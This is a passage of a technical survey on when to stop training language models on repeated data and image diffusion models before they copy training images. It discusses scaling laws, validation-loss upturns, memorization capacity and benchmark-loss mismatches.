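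An alarm that predicts late generalization could help someone with many unfinished runs and limited computing time decide which ones to continue. The natural use would be to extend the patience after an alarm and still choose the checkpoint by held-out accuracy. A false alarm would then waste computation but leave the saved checkpoint intact, and a missed alarm would leave the run no worse off than under the ordinary patience rule. Stopping at the alarm itself, as Golwala tried, usually ends training before the network has generalized.

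## Language models and image generators trained on repeated data

A patience rule stops a grokking run far too early. Language models have rarely faced that risk, because for years most of them saw each text about once and training stopped when the computing budget ran out. As new text becomes scarce, developers repeat the text they have, and validation loss again starts to rise during training. Overfitting is a more severe problem for image generators, because a network that minimizes its training loss exactly can only copy its training images.

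### One pass through the text

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. If every batch contains only text that the model has never seen, the loss measured on each batch before the weight update is a loss on new data. Training loss and validation loss then stay close, apart from the effect of duplicated passages, and validation loss has no upturn that could be used to choose a stopping point.

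The standard formula for planning such runs is the "Chinchilla" scaling law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} .$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to many small runs. $E$ is the loss that no amount of training removes. In the formula, more text always lowers the loss, so the run ends when the compute budget is used up. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, and for a fixed budget the predicted loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per weight.

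This assumes an unlimited supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the compute used for training grows fourfold each year while the text on the web grows by about 3%. The shortage is worse in areas such as mathematics, code and languages with few speakers. A developer with enough compute for more than one pass over the available text has to repeat it, and the second pass no longer tests the model on new data.

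### Validation loss turns up again

Repeating the training data a few times does no harm. In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), validation loss fell steadily when models saw the data four times, but models trained mostly on ordinary next-token prediction overfitted at 128 repetitions.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained transformers on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. Training loss kept falling, but for a network of fixed size, validation loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 passes through the data and then rose. On 100 million tokens, the best number of passes fell from 21 for the smallest network to 6 for the largest. The runs used no weight decay and a constant step size, and most settings were run only once.

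In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (June 2026) trained a model with 150 million weights on 75 million tokens. Validation loss reached its minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16, then rose for the remaining 84 epochs and ended well above its value after the first epoch.

The position of the minimum depends on the training recipe as much as on the data. Chen and colleagues varied the examples at each pass, for instance by replacing some input tokens with random ones or by predicting the text backwards:

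| Training | Lowest validation loss | Epoch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 4.015 | 16 |
| 15% random tokens | 3.841 | 28 |
| 5% random tokens, backwards prediction, targets further ahead | 3.805 | 68 |
| The same with 15% random tokens | 3.879 | 292 |

The last row has by far the latest minimum but not the lowest, so being able to train longer without overfitting doesn't prove that a model is better.

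Weight decay has a similar effect. Kim and colleagues found that on 200 million tokens, too many passes or too many weights raised the loss under the usual weight decay of 0.1. When they tuned weight decay, step size and the number of passes together for each network, the loss fell steadily up to their largest network, which had 1.4 billion weights and a best weight decay of 3.2. The best number of passes was 16 for networks with 150 and 300 million weights, and 8 for those with 600 million and 1.4 billion.

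Averaging the outputs of several independently trained networks also moves the minimum of the validation loss later. Yang and colleagues found that the best epoch grew as the 0.27 power of the number of networks, so it came about 45% later for four networks than for one. A developer who plans to use an average should therefore measure the validation loss of the average, as Ranjan and colleagues recommend for image classifiers, because the minimum for a single network comes too early.

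### Can a formula give the minimum in advance?

Yang and colleagues also developed a theory of repeated training, using a model with fixed random features trained on the same batches in the same order at every pass. They derive how the test loss grows late in training and how averaging suppresses that growth. They call the match with their language models only "qualitatively consistent", and the theory does not predict the 9 or the 21. For a quantitative match, they would have to account for networks that learn their own features, the optimizer, and how weights and tokens in a transformer correspond to features and examples in the theory.

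An empirical formula gets closer. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion weights for up to 16 passes, and added a penalty to the Chinchilla law. For $U$ unique tokens and $k$ passes, the simplest version is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(Uk)^{\beta}} + P\,(k-1)\,\frac{N}{U} .$$

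Repetition lowers the third term and raises the fourth. This is a balance rule that a developer can solve before training starts, with weights per unique token as its crude measure of capacity. Setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives

$$k_{\text{best}} = \left(\frac{\beta B\, U^{1-\beta}}{P\,N}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)} .$$

With the fitted $\beta$ of 0.43, the best number of passes grows as $U^{0.4}$ and shrinks as $N^{0.7}$. This one-constant penalty explains 95% of the variation in loss on runs with repeated data, and a version with four constants explains 99%. An earlier law by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in which repeated text loses its value but never does harm, explains 58%.

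The runs of Yang and of Chen offer an outside check, since neither entered the fit. The table puts their settings into the four-constant version, counting all weights including the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into vectors), as Lovelace and colleagues do:

| Weights | Unique tokens | Passes, from the formula | Passes, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 49 million | 100 million | 19 | 21 |
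| 162 million | 100 million | 9 | 9 |
| 834 million | 100 million | 3 | 6 |
| 162 million | 10 million | 6 | 14 |
| 150 million (Chen) | 75 million | 9 | 16 |

The formula is good enough to plan a run but not to replace validation. It gets the effect of network size roughly right but the direction of the corpus-size effect wrong. Yang and colleagues found that the best number of passes falls slightly as the corpus grows, by a factor of 1.4 for ten times the text. The 10-million-token corpus is also smaller than any that Lovelace and colleagues used. Weight decay cannot explain the gaps, because Yang and Chen used less of it than the fitted runs did, which should have made their minima come earlier. The step-size schedule may matter, because Lovelace and colleagues trained a separate run for each number of passes and lowered the step size towards its end, while the other two groups read the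 minimum off one long run.

Lovelace and colleagues tested their law by using it to choose the network size and number of passes for a given amount of data and computation. For 500 million tokens and $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, it gave 2.2 billion weights and 3 passes, and the trained network had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 17.7. The Chinchilla law, in which repeated text counts as new, gave 700 million weights and 10 passes, and the perplexity was 20.4. This result supports using the law for planning, but it doesn't show that 3 passes was the best stopping point for that network, because network size and number of passes changed together.

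The constants are also specific to the training recipe. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty constant $P$ by about 70%, and Lovelace and colleagues refitted the law for each value.

Two other 2026 laws have no upturn in loss. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, treat each repetition of a text as adding less information than the one before. Their law predicted a loss computed from benchmark scores, with a mean error of 0.15%, for models of up to 7 billion weights trained on up to 425 billion tokens. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, convert repeated tokens into an equivalent amount of fresh text, which approaches a ceiling as repetition increases. They recommend training until the run reaches 90% of that ceiling, which is a plateau rule. Extrapolated, the rule gives the popular figure of four passes only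 for models of about 3 billion weights with about 20 tokens per weight, and fewer passes for larger models or larger corpora. Laws of this kind can show when further passes would improve the model too little to justify the compute, but not when they would make it worse.

### How many bits a weight can hold

Another approach measures how much a network can memorize and compares that with the size of the training text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models of the GPT type on random data, where there is no pattern to learn and any improvement over guessing must be memorization. As the dataset grew, the total number of memorized bits rose and then leveled off, at about 3.6 bits per weight. On real text, their models memorized until this capacity was full. With still more data, memorization of individual examples declined and the models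 began to generalize. (They call this "grokking", though here the change comes with more data and not with more training.)

The estimate helps explain why single-pass training is safe. Suppose a model with a billion weights has trained on 20 billion tokens and its loss is 2.5 nats, or 3.6 bits, per token. To memorize the whole text, the model would have to store everything it fails to predict, about 72 billion bits. It has room for 3.6 billion bits, so it can store at most a twentieth of that information.

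A network's capacity to memorize does not predict when validation loss starts to rise on repeated text. The smallest network of Yang and colleagues has about 49 million weights, enough to store about 180 million bits. Its 100 million training tokens contain roughly 600 million bits that it can't predict, so it could never memorize more than a third of them. Its validation loss still started to rise after 21 passes. The 162-million-weight network has about enough room for the whole text, but the best number of passes declines as networks grow, with no special change at that size.

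A bit count of this kind is a constant multiplied by the number of weights, so it adds little to the ratio $N/U$ that Lovelace and colleagues already use. It also doesn't change during training, so no peak or plateau rule can use it. The constant is uncertain too. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data measurement on small transformers of six widths and found 0.78 bits per weight, less than a quarter of the earlier figure. These figures are the largest amounts that the networks stored from the datasets tried, not upper limits. Anyone using such a figure would have to measure it for their own architecture and training recipe.

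### Does the upturn matter?

Jinjie Ni and colleagues argue in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* that rising validation loss is a poor reason to stop training. They trained an ordinary language model with a billion weights for 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens. Its scores on multiple-choice benchmarks kept improving after validation loss began to rise.

Their explanation is overconfidence, the same mismatch between loss and accuracy that affects image classifiers. On a multiple-choice question, the model picks the option to which it assigns the lowest loss, so only the differences between options affect its choice. If the right answer has a loss of 30 and the wrong one 32, and more training raises these to 34 and 39, the model has become worse at predicting both texts, but its preference for the right answer has grown from 2 to 5. Ni and colleagues measured these quantities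 during the run and found that the losses on right and wrong options both rose after the upturn, while the gap kept widening. This happened with validation text from the training source and with text from elsewhere.

Overfitting eventually lowers benchmark scores too, but typically much later than it worsens validation loss. For ordinary models trained on a billion tokens repeated 96 times, scaling from 1 to 8 billion weights made benchmark results worse.

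Qin and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in July 2026. They plotted benchmark results against validation loss for models that had trained on repeated text and for models that had trained on paraphrases of it. All the points fell on one curve, and they concluded that validation loss predicts downstream ability regardless of the training strategy. The two studies differ in almost every respect:

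| | Ni and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | 1 billion | 14 to 600 million |
| Unique text | 1.5 billion tokens | 30 million to 30 billion tokens |
| Points compared | checkpoints of one run | finished runs |
| Weight decay and step size | fixed | tuned for low validation loss |
| Benchmarks | multiple choice | accuracy on five tasks, and loss on correct answers |

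Both findings can be true, and the third row of the table is probably the main reason. Qin and colleagues compared runs that they had tuned for low validation loss, and whose losses flattened with repetition instead of rising. These models are probably about equally overconfident, so differences in loss mostly reflect differences in what they have learned. Ni and colleagues followed one model past its minimum validation loss, where its confidence was changing quickly. As with capacity measures, a signal that is good for ranking finished networks can still be bad for ranking the epochs of a single run.

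Part of the agreement Qin and colleagues found is also less surprising because, on benchmarks where small models score near chance, they used the loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy, and one loss should predict another fairly well. But accuracy on the other tasks fell on one curve too.

Results from Chen and colleagues also fit this reading. They evaluated eight models, each near its lowest validation loss. The seven trained on altered text all had a lower loss than the ordinary model, and their average benchmark scores were 0.2 to 2.3 points higher. Among those seven, a lower loss did not always mean a higher score, since the model with the best score had the fourth-lowest loss. The benchmarks are too noisy at this size for small differences in score to be meaningful.

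Stopping at the minimum of validation loss is therefore likely to be too early if the goal is to answer questions, and about right if the goal is to assign accurate probabilities to text. Tracking benchmark scores would be more direct, provided the final test uses different questions. Applying the temperature scaling of Berta and colleagues to each checkpoint before computing its validation loss would also help. If overconfidence is the whole explanation, the corrected loss should keep falling for as long as the benchmark scores rise.

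Changing the training task delays overfitting. Ni and colleagues also trained diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, so the task differs on every pass. After 480 passes over a billion tokens, such a model scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, against 41% for the ordinary model, and was still improving. These models also eventually overfit with smaller corpora and larger model sizes.

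### Image generators: two clocks

Image diffusion models learn to predict the random noise added to training pictures. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. A model that fit the training data exactly would always end at one of the training pictures, so a model must stop short of an exact fit to produce new ones.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when diffusion models begin to copy their training images. They trained networks of about 4 million weights on between 128 and 32,768 small grayscale photographs of faces. At intervals, they generated 10,000 pictures and scored their quality with a standard measure that compares the statistics of generated and real images. They counted a picture as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the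 second nearest.

Picture quality reached its best level after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. The network began copying training images after about 300 steps per image in the dataset, which is about 150,000 steps for 512 images and almost 10 million for 32,768. Between these times, it made good pictures that were not copies. By these figures, this window exists only for datasets of a little over 300 images or more, and each additional image lengthens it by about 300 steps.

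Language models show something similar when training is measured in steps. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the best number of passes over the corpus changed little with its size, so with ten times the text, the best stopping point came after about seven times as many steps.

Copying starts later with larger datasets even when networks have seen each of their images equally often. Bonnaire and colleagues showed this by using the whole dataset in every training step. Their explanation is that the function that fits every image exactly is very irregular, and networks learn smooth functions long before irregular ones.

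They solve a simplified model in which this can be followed exactly. Only the last layer trains, and as in linear regression, the model learns each direction in weight space at a speed set by its eigenvalue. When there are many images and even more weights, the eigenvalues split into two groups. The fast group does not depend on the number of images, and learning it lets the model generate good images. The slow group encodes details specific to the training set, and the time needed to learn it grows in proportion to the number of images. If there are more images than weights, the model can't memorize them however long it trains.

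This is a rare case where a plateau rule based on capacity ought to work. The degrees of freedom, which are the sum of the fitted fractions over all directions, would rise while the model learned the fast group, stay almost level through the window, and rise again once copying began, so stopping on the level stretch would be right. The rule failed in the earlier linear examples because useful and useless directions had overlapping speeds, or because a slow direction carried signal. This prediction comes from the simplified model and would need testing on real image networks, where nobody can read off the degrees of freedom.

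Validation loss also works well here. In the face experiments, the loss on 2,048 held-out images consistently started rising before copying appeared, because the network has to overfit for a while before it can reproduce whole pictures. If picture quality has already leveled off, stopping when the loss starts to rise doesn't reduce quality and leaves a safety margin before copying begins. With few training images, the loss may start rising before quality peaks, and then no stopping time gives both good and original pictures.

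Across networks of 1 to 16 million weights, doubling the width halved both training times, so their ratio stayed the same. A bigger network therefore needs an earlier stop, but the dataset alone determined whether there was a window between the two times in which to stop.

The linear growth suggests a way to predict copying that takes little compute. One could train on a small subset until copying appears, then multiply that time by the ratio of the dataset sizes to estimate when it will appear in the full run. The figure of 300 steps per image will not transfer, because Bonnaire and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum. On synthetic data, the Adam optimizer, which most developers of diffusion models use, reached both times in far fewer steps.
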